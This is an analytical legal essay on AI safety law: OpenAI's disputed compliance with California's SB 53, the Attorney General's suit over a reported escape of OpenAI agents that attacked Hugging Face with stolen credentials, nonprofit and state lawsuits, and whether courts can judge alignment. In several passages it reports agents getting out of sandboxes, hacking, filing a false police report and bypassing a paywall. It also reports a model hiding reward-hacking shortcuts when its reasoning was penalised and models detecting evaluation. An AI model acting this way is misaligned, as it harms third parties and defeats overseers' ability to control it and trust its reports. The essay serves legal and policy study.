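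When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, he referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A federal law that would displace the state laws was still a proposal in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's version of the proposal, warns that Congress could displace the state laws before a federal system is ready to replace them.

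### One line in a table

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused the company of breaking SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The dispute concerns one line of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table lists dangerous capabilities, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". So before OpenAI's own staff use the model widely, the company needs protection against it escaping human control.

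OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The Midas Project argued that this was enough to trigger the requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The autonomy condition comes from the column on risks, which describes how a model might get past OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The neighbouring safeguards column does not mention autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

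OpenAI needs to win on this point because it nearly conceded the rest. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for the report its framework requires on the risks of internal use.

OpenAI could try to argue that the model never reached High, because it had no definitive evidence that the model did and applied the label as a precaution when it could not rule that out. But OpenAI also wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards", and a judge would probably not let it treat the model as High for only some of those safeguards.

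### How a judge might read it

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the Midas Project. The line sets a condition on where the model is used but none on what else it can do. The line above it limits a different set of safeguards to external deployment, so the drafters knew how to add a condition when they wanted one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

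Judges also try to read a document as a whole, so that no part of it is redundant. A second table in the framework says that if a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category, the response is to require a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that it always considered the two capabilities together. But if the cybersecurity line also required autonomy, it would add little to the second table, which already covers every category. On the Midas Project's reading, both tables have a purpose, because cyber capability triggers the safeguards by itself and other capabilities do so only in combination with autonomy. But the second table is headed "Potential response", so a judge might not give it much weight.

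OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards exist to stop a model from breaking out of its test environment or sabotaging research, and a model that loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to do either. A critic could reply that the framework is supposed to be cautious. OpenAI labeled the model High because it could not rule out dangerous cyber skills. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have applied the safeguards.

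When the other rules of interpretation leave a contract unclear, courts applying California law interpret it against the party that caused the uncertainty. OpenAI wrote its framework alone, and nobody else had a chance to negotiate it. But a framework is not a contract, and judges are reluctant to penalise anyone for breaking a requirement that could fairly be read as allowing what they did. The same concern about fairness helped LabMD defeat the FTC's vague order. It should help OpenAI less, because the FTC, not LabMD, wrote that order.

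OpenAI's explanation in the system card is weak evidence of what the line originally meant, because the company wrote the explanation when it needed the line to mean that. SB 53 let OpenAI change its framework and publish its reasons, and the Midas Project argued that the company should at least have clarified the wording before releasing the model.

In April 2025, before the dispute, Zach Stein-Perlman, an outsider who follows AI companies' safety commitments, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. In a footnote he considered whether autonomy also mattered and called the result confusing. His interpretation supports the Midas Project's reading as the more natural one, but his confusion supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear.

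The attorney general could demand emails from the drafting, which could show what OpenAI meant. But SB 53 makes developers publish their frameworks so that outsiders can hold them to the text, which is a good reason not to let a private understanding override the published text. On balance, the Midas Project has the stronger reading, though OpenAI's has some merit.

### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

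Autonomy would matter even if the Midas Project won on the wording, because an appendix to the framework lists establishing that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously as one of several ways to meet the misalignment standard. The two readings differ in who has the burden of proof. On OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, while on the Midas Project's, OpenAI had to establish, before using the model widely, that it did not. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on other tests as proxies, so whichever side has to prove the point could easily lose.

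Irregular, a security company that tested the model, provides some of the best evidence for OpenAI in its *Model Evaluation*. Other evidence counts against OpenAI.

| Evidence | Does it suggest autonomy? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, the model finished none and often failed to adapt when its assumptions were wrong | No | OpenAI's framework treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do |
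| OpenAI's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, judged that the model lacked it | No | The company was judging its own product |
| The model completed attacks in 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated networks | Yes | The networks were easier to attack than well-defended real ones |
| US government testers saw it keep making progress over tens of hours | Yes | Their experts may have guided it |

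The 12 successes should also be interpreted carefully because OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each network and counted one success as a pass. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would still have a 56% chance of passing.

The most direct evidence would come from a new experiment, in which experts could give a preserved copy of the model a single goal, such as stealing a file from a realistic, well-defended network, and let it run many times without help. The judge would first have to decide how often the model needed to succeed, because OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as an "ability" and set no success rate. Records of how long staff left the model working alone, and what it achieved, would also help.

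### Three models without risk tiers

A second allegation from the Midas Project is far easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53. It describes three tiers of risk for each of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It also covers harmful manipulation but sets no tiers for it.

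The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A judge could check this by reading what OpenAI published with each model, without needing an expert to run a test.

The judge would still have to find that OpenAI had a duty to publish the tiers, and the framework is vaguer about this than the allegation suggests. OpenAI promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publish "details" of its assessments, but does not expressly promise to publish the tier. SB 53 fills much of this gap by requiring the developer to summarise the results of assessments made under its framework. If OpenAI assigned a tier, that is surely one of the results. If it never assigned one, it would have to explain why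 doing so was inappropriate or impracticable for three models in a row.

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It said the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the new document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because the new document's top two tiers use almost the same wording as the older framework's High and Critical levels. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, so a careful reader could infer that Astra belonged in tier 3.

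The answer is less convincing for loss of control. The Midas Project points out that the older framework has no such category, and in the newer one OpenAI says that it currently estimates how likely and how severe such risks are. OpenAI should therefore have had results to summarise, although it could argue that the misalignment tests it published were enough.

If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million.

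### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI announced the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. According to Boone, the company said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability.

The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. He argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during testing and put them in an environment it should have known was flawed. He also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

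The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance but not SB 53, although Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 enforces only the published framework, and a company may have many internal policies outside it. The law also offers the state little except a penalty, whereas Bonta wants orders that would change how OpenAI works. He could still bring SB 53 into the case later through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws.

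The two legal grounds lead to different trials. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, so a court would compare what the company said with what it did. "Robust" monitoring would need a definition, as it did in the Horizon case. Constant oversight would be easier to check. If OpenAI promised it for its experiments, as the complaint alleges, the logs should show whether anyone was watching during those two and a half days. The judge would need the company's exact words, because a complaint tends to paraphrase them unfavourably.

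The exact wording of a framework matters. Two months before the attack, OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolation and cannot freely reach the internet. Bonta could argue that the attack proved this false. OpenAI could reply that the restrictions existed but the agents defeated them, and that the sentence comes from a passage about employees stealing its models, which has little to do with agents escaping.

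A public nuisance in California is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, so to rule on the nuisance claim, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI's way of testing models was unreasonable. SB 53 was supposed to avoid that question. Following all of its own policies would not guarantee OpenAI a win, and it could win despite breaking them if it showed that they were stricter than necessary.

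Bonta asks for civil penalties, an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance. Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, accused the state of singling out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, but Bonta says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case continues, the court can order OpenAI to produce more.

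Later improvements are not a defense to a claim about what happened in July, but they could affect the remedy. A judge has less reason to order monitoring that OpenAI has already introduced, unless the state shows that the company might drop it.

### Does the law reward weak promises?

Under SB 53, a developer that promises to run 500 attack tests on each model and runs 480 has broken its promise, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and runs 50 may not have. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low minimum, which is "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

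Developers have weakened their frameworks since 2025, but it is hard to show that SB 53 caused this. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. An earlier version had promised that independent outsiders would audit the company's safety assessments. The new one provides for outside testing if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. Stein-Perlman called this weaker but more honest, because he thought OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. That is also a fair point in favour of SB 53, since it is better for a company to promise less and keep its word than to break an ambitious promise.

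In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to reverse the change and to replace descriptive danger thresholds with numerical ones. The timing fits the theory that developers avoid promises a state can enforce, but competition between developers would explain the change equally well.

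OpenAI's decision to publish a second framework is better evidence. It wrote that the Frontier Governance Framework meets "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. If the February dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that the disputed line is not in the document that binds it. In the newer framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" instead. The second framework also has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI uses it to comply with the EU's Code of Practice as well and needed a document that fit both laws. The attorney general could reply that OpenAI describes the two frameworks as covering its practices "together".

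Even a promise that sounds strict can leave the developer a way out. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI announced that it was pausing the internal activities that did not yet meet its stronger security requirements and had begun monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. This partial pause does not necessarily break the promise, because the framework's wording ends the halt once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI decides what they are. A separate passage still requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but that requirement is open-ended.

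Several legal rules limit a developer's incentive to promise little in its framework. A developer that weakens its framework has to publish its reasons, so journalists and competitors will notice. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies outside the framework, so a developer that promises little there takes a legal risk if it boasts about safety elsewhere. In the EU, the Commission can examine whether the safeguards were adequate as well as whether the developer followed its framework.

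California could go further by requiring each framework to name the tests the developer will run and the results that would stop a release. The developer would choose both, since the state could not easily do so itself. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. A developer could still choose easy tests, but everyone could see that it had, and a court would have a number to apply.

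## Can a court decide whether an AI system is aligned?

Some American states have asked for a court order that depends on alignment, or how well an AI system's aims match what people intend. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged harm to young users. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they also want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are "aligned with human values". Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) attributes the demand to only some of the suits and describes the condition as demonstrable alignment.

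A court would have to choose whether to order OpenAI to ensure alignment or to demonstrate it. Ensuring it would mean guaranteeing how a model behaves from then on, while demonstrating it would require only enough evidence on the day of the hearing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. But the states filed them separately, so judges in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere could interpret the same phrase differently.

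### Why a court might be unable to decide

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked what courts are good for in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). People take part in an election by voting and in a negotiation by bargaining. In court, Fuller argued, they take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour. This only works if they have some principle to argue from. Two companies told only that a judge will pick "the better model" would not know what to prove.

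Fuller also thought courts were badly suited to problems he called polycentric, in which every part of the answer affects every other part. He compared them to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the rest. One of his examples was a will that left a mixed collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Whether a museum should get a particular painting depends on which others it gets, so the museums can't argue about the paintings one at a time. Training a model is a bit like this. If a court ordered a developer to make its chatbot refuse more questions about poisons, the chatbot might also start refusing toxicologists, who would have had no chance to object because they weren't part of the case. Fuller conceded that almost every lawsuit is somewhat polycentric, so the question is how much a court can handle.

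In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the US Supreme Court listed six signs that a dispute is a "political question", which federal courts must leave to the elected branches. One is a lack of "judicially discoverable and manageable standards", meaning criteria a judge could find in the law and apply. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the Court relied on this sign to dismiss challenges to partisan gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. North Carolina's Republicans had designed one of the maps to win ten of the state's 13 seats. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a 5–4 majority that some partisanship is allowed and that nobody had found a sound way to decide how much is too much.

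Someone who doubts that courts can judge alignment could put these ideas together as follows:

1. A court needs a criterion that it can apply to the evidence.
2. Alignment concerns how a system would behave in situations that nobody has seen yet.
3. No accepted test measures that.
4. So a court cannot decide whether a system is aligned.

The argument does not distinguish between a criterion, which defines what counts as aligned, and a test, which is a way of finding out whether a system meets the criterion. "Never lies to its developer about what it has done" is a fairly clear criterion, even though nobody has a reliable test for it. "Aligned with human values" lacks both a clear criterion and a reliable test. Courts often decide cases without reliable tests, but they are much less used to deciding them without a criterion.

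### How well the replies work

One reply to the demand for a test is that courts already infer people's intentions from their actions. A jury might conclude that a bookkeeper meant to steal because she forged invoices, opened a new bank account and deleted her messages. It could reason in much the same way about an AI agent that switched off a log, copied a file without permission and reported that it had done nothing unusual. I think this reply is right about particular acts, which a jury could judge without understanding the model's weights. But alignment is a much larger question than the intent behind one act, and is closer to asking whether somebody has good character.

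American courts occasionally have to judge a person's character, because the law requires new citizens to have "good moral character". In *Repouille v. United States* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered the application of a man who had killed his severely disabled 13-year-old son. Hand took the test to be the moral conventions generally accepted at the time, but admitted that the judges had no way of checking what those were and that their answer was tentative. They ruled against the man but left him free to apply again, because only the five years before an application counted and the killing now lay outside that period. Unlike those judges, a court asked about a model's values would have no single known act or fixed period to consider.

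Courts can also sometimes rule on how someone or something will behave in unseen situations. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a Texas jury deciding on a death sentence had to predict whether the defendant would be violent in future, and psychiatrists testified that he would. The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three. The Court still allowed the testimony and relied on cross-examination to expose its weaknesses. The case shows that courts can decide such questions, but it also gives a reason to doubt that they should. AI experts have a big advantage over those psychiatrists because they can test copies of a model in thousands of invented situations, although some models can detect that they are being evaluated.

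Another reply is that a court can always reach a result by applying the burden of proof, even when the evidence doesn't show whether a system is aligned. If a customer has to prove that a chatbot is misaligned and nobody can tell, the developer wins. If an order lets OpenAI develop self-improving models only once it proves that they are aligned, the same lack of evidence means that OpenAI loses. But because the result would depend on who has the burden, we would learn almost nothing about the model from it.

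The burden of proof also can't make up for a missing criterion. A judge can ask whether an agent more likely than not lied to its developer, but before asking whether the agent is more likely than not aligned with human values, the judge has to decide whose values count and how many lapses are allowed.

The reply to *Baker* is that it concerns the separation of powers, not difficult facts. Justice William Brennan's opinion says roughly this, and the Court let voters go ahead with their complaint that Tennessee had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901. A judge who decides whether a chatbot matches its contract takes no decision away from a legislature. If a legislature wrote "aligned" into a statute, it would be asking the courts to apply the word. The doctrine also binds only federal courts. North Carolina's highest court ruled in 2022 that it could decide partisan gerrymandering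 claims under the state's constitution, then ruled in 2023, after an election had changed its majority, that it could not. Whether a court finds a question manageable seems to depend partly on its judges.

This reply is legally correct, but the underlying difficulty remains, because private law has its own rules for terms that are too vague. In *Scammell v Ouston* (1941), Britain's House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to buy a van "on hire-purchase terms" because such terms varied so much that nobody could tell which ones the parties had meant. A contract that promised an "aligned" chatbot without further detail might fail for the same reason. An English judge would try hard to avoid that result, perhaps by reading the word together with whatever the developer had published about how the chatbot should behave.

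Justice Elena Kagan argued in her *Rucho* dissent that courts could strike down maps as extreme as North Carolina's without knowing exactly how much partisan advantage was too much. Experts had used computers to draw thousands of alternative maps for the state that followed ordinary districting criteria and ignored party advantage. Over 99% of one expert's 24,518 maps would have elected at least one more Democrat than the real map. A court could similarly find that a model is misaligned if it sabotages its developer's monitoring in half of all tests, because that model is misaligned on any sensible definition.

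So the argument fails against a clause that has a clear criterion but only an imperfect test. It mostly succeeds against "aligned with human values", except in extreme cases.

### Why the missing test matters

*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, offers some indirect evidence of how much honest experts would disagree. It measures how well people and AI models judge AI safety research by asking them to pick the better of two research proposals, with experts' labels as the right answers. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

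Two people who each matched the labels 77% of the time and made their mistakes independently would agree with each other on only about 65% of the pairs (0.77² + 0.23²). Opposing experts could therefore disagree about a third of the time without either being biased or careless. A judge could not rely on an AI system instead. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

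The 77% suggests that specialists' opinions about what makes AI safer are an unreliable basis for a verdict unless they come with measurements. It does not measure the accuracy of expert evidence on alignment, because judging a research proposal is different from judging a finished system.

Measurements can also be misleading. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training mistake in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this did not show that it was taking fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

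Suppose a developer offered that 61% fall in court as proof that its model had become more honest. The figure would be accurate, and an expert who only read the model's reasoning might well accept it as proof. A better expert would look directly for the shortcuts, for example by checking whether a model that was asked to fix a program had edited the program's tests instead. This works for coding because the expert can inspect the edited file. Checking whether a model had quietly given worse advice than it could have would be harder.

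### Four clauses, from easiest to hardest

The answer depends a lot on the wording of the contract, law or court order. Here are four clauses that someone who cares about alignment might write.

| Clause | Proof | Likely fight | Order a court could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ran and published test X" | Test logs and the publication | Whether the developer ran all of X, and on the version it sold | Run X and publish the results by a set date |
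| "Fails less than *p*% of the time on test set D" | New runs on a preserved copy | How many runs count, who grades them, and whether the developer trained the model on D | Do not sell a version that fails more often when a named laboratory tests it |
| "Took reasonable steps to detect deception" | Records of what the developer knew and did, and expert evidence on what others did | What counts as deception, and which extra steps were worth their cost | Damages for the past, or a list of named steps for the future |
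| "Is aligned with human values" | None that the parties would accept, except in extreme cases | Whose values count, and how much misbehaviour is too much | In practice, probably a ban |

A court could quickly decide a dispute about the published test, but a developer could run the test, publish terrible results and still comply.

The clause with a percentage is less simple than it looks, because models can give different answers to the same question. Say *p* is 1 and D contains 2,000 tasks, so the model has to fail fewer than 20. If it fails 22 on average and the failures are independent, it has about a 30% chance of passing a single run. A developer that ran the test five times and reported only the best result would have about an 83% chance of reporting a pass. Averaging ten runs would cut the chance of a wrong pass to about 8%. The parties should therefore put the number of runs in the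 contract. D should also be kept secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on it.

This clause is decidable because it covers only situations in D. It therefore gives customers no promise about what an agent will do when faced with a new kind of temptation.

If the standard is whether the developer "took reasonable steps to detect deception," the court would judge the developer's conduct rather than the model, which courts are used to doing. Google's report would be useful evidence. A developer that relied entirely on its model's written admissions in 2027 would have trouble calling that reasonable, because a leading competitor had publicly described the problem. The parties would still have to agree on what deception is. If a chatbot tells a lawyer that it checked a citation when it did not, one expert may call that a lie and the other an ordinary error. An order governing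 the developer's future conduct would have to name the required steps, since a court threw out the order against LabMD for being too vague.

Finally, suppose a 16-year-old asks a chatbot about contraception and asks it not to tell her parents. Some people think a chatbot with good values would help her, and others think it would send her to her parents. A judge would have no legal basis for calling either view *the* human one. The parties to a contract could settle this for one product by specifying what the chatbot should do, but then the judge would be enforcing those instructions and could ignore the words "human values".

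### Could alignment mean obeying the law?

One way to avoid choosing between people's values is to use the law, which judges already know how to apply. In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay argues that law made by democratic processes is the best available record of what a society values. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues have a narrower aim. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break a core set of laws, even if the person in charge tells them to. Obedience to the user is not enough, because an agent perfectly aligned with its user could help him commit fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues think the law could give AI agents duties without treating them as legal persons.

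This would give courts the criterion they lack. For example, the complaint that Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits filed in November alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. A judge could fairly easily decide whether the law would have allowed a person to break into the database. The paywall incident is less clear, because computer misuse laws do not plainly forbid every way of bypassing one.

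Filing a false report is usually a crime only if the person knows it is false, and it is not obvious what it means for a model to know this. The law would need a substitute test, such as whether the information available to the agent contradicted the report. Many laws also contain open-ended clauses, such as a duty to take "reasonable care", which the agent would have to interpret.

Obeying the law is also only part of what most people want from alignment. A chatbot that flatters a depressed user, or gives mediocre advice when it could give good advice, may break no law. And laws conflict across borders, so an agent may be unable to obey the laws of every country where it has users.

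Most importantly, the criterion does not include a test. Nobody can yet prove that an agent that obeyed the law in 10,000 trials will obey it when it meets a new opportunity to cheat. So the proposal works much better for deciding who pays after an agent breaks a law than for deciding whether an agent is safe to release. A court order simply to obey the law would have the same weakness as the LabMD order.

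### The request to freeze AI development

Irreplaceable Education Fund and its nonprofit allies are trying to avoid the need for a test of alignment in their suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that the companies know there is "no reliable method to control their AI systems". If the companies' own statements establish that, the court would not have to find that any particular model is misaligned.

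EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes two orders the nonprofits want. One would bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than the most capable one it had on 12 November 2026. The other would bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

Neither order mentions alignment, which makes them easier to enforce than the one the eight states want. But "more capable" is also open-ended. It may be unclear whether the term covers a model that writes better software than its predecessor but knows less biology, or one that is both safer and more useful because it no longer often ignores instructions. A judge might prefer a limit on the computing power used in training, which the company's records would show. But better training methods can get more out of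 the same computing power, so companies could keep improving their models while obeying that limit. The order on research would lead to arguments about the word "autonomously", such as whether an engineer who approves an AI system's plan each morning is directing the work.

EconoTimes mentions no condition that would end the freeze on development. A company could still ask the court to lift it, because California law allows a court to change or lift an injunction if the facts or the law change materially, or if justice requires it. The company would argue that a new safety method had removed the danger, and the burden of proof would now be on the company. To decide whether the method worked, the judge would have to address the alignment question that the suit avoids at the start.

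In September, Florida asked the judge in its own case against OpenAI for a more practical order, which would bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request is still pending, as Claims Journal reports. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* calls this condition "third-party guardrails". After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. A judge can check whether an outside body has approved a model, but somebody still has to choose that body and tell it what to look for.

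### Will the nonprofits' case get that far?

To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofits, as private plaintiffs, must first show that they lost money or property. According to Swenson, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports this argument. In that case, the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can qualify if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as it does not spend them on the lawsuit itself.

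The nonprofits also have to identify something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Releasing systems that hack other people's computers is the easiest to prove, because there are logs and victims. Developing "superintelligence" is the hardest, because the court would have to define it and then decide why working towards it breaks the law. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. They could prove the hacking and still not get a freeze, because a judge could order better containment instead.

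The executives' warnings prove less than the nonprofits need. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, but that is one man's estimate for the whole technology, and a court cannot use it as the failure rate of a model. Anthropic's share registration documents may help the nonprofits more. In them, the company told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Courts usually grant injunctions only when paying damages afterwards would be inadequate, and Anthropic comes close to conceding that it would be.

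In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) thinks the evidence of real safety problems is much stronger than the case for a freeze. He objects that the complaint treats an incomplete understanding of AI as if it meant having no control over it. Nobody can predict everything an aircraft or a medicine will do, and we still allow both. The objection is fair, but aircraft and medicines have to pass tests that regulators accept, and there is no equivalent test of alignment for the most advanced AI models.

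Even if the nonprofits are entitled to sue, the judge may decline to decide the case. California courts can abstain from Unfair Competition Law claims that would require them to settle complex economic policy, do a regulator's job, or issue an order too burdensome to supervise when better remedies exist. This power to abstain is separate from the federal political question doctrine and gives judges a good deal of discretion.

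A court may abstain even when the standard is a number. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a nursing home resident relied on a California law that required 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day. The appeal court upheld the dismissal of the case because it thought the state's health department was better placed to decide whether each home complied. In *Shuts v. Covenant Holdco* (2012), another California appeal court let a similar staffing claim go ahead.

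The companies will say that a freeze on AI is a far bigger policy decision than nurse staffing. They can add that California's legislature has already considered the most capable models and, in SB 53, chose to require safety frameworks rather than ban development. The nonprofits' best answer is that the court has no regulator to defer to, because no US agency licenses the development of these models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but according to EconoTimes, it has no mandatory timeline or sanction. Congress may still act, since the Democrats, who won it back in November, have stressed the need to regulate AI.

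I expect a judge to be much more willing to hear the claims about hacking than the request for a freeze. The hacking claims resemble California's case against OpenAI, and they could end in an order with specific terms. With a freeze, the judge would have to decide for years whether each new model was more capable than the last, and eventually whether one of them was safe enough to build.
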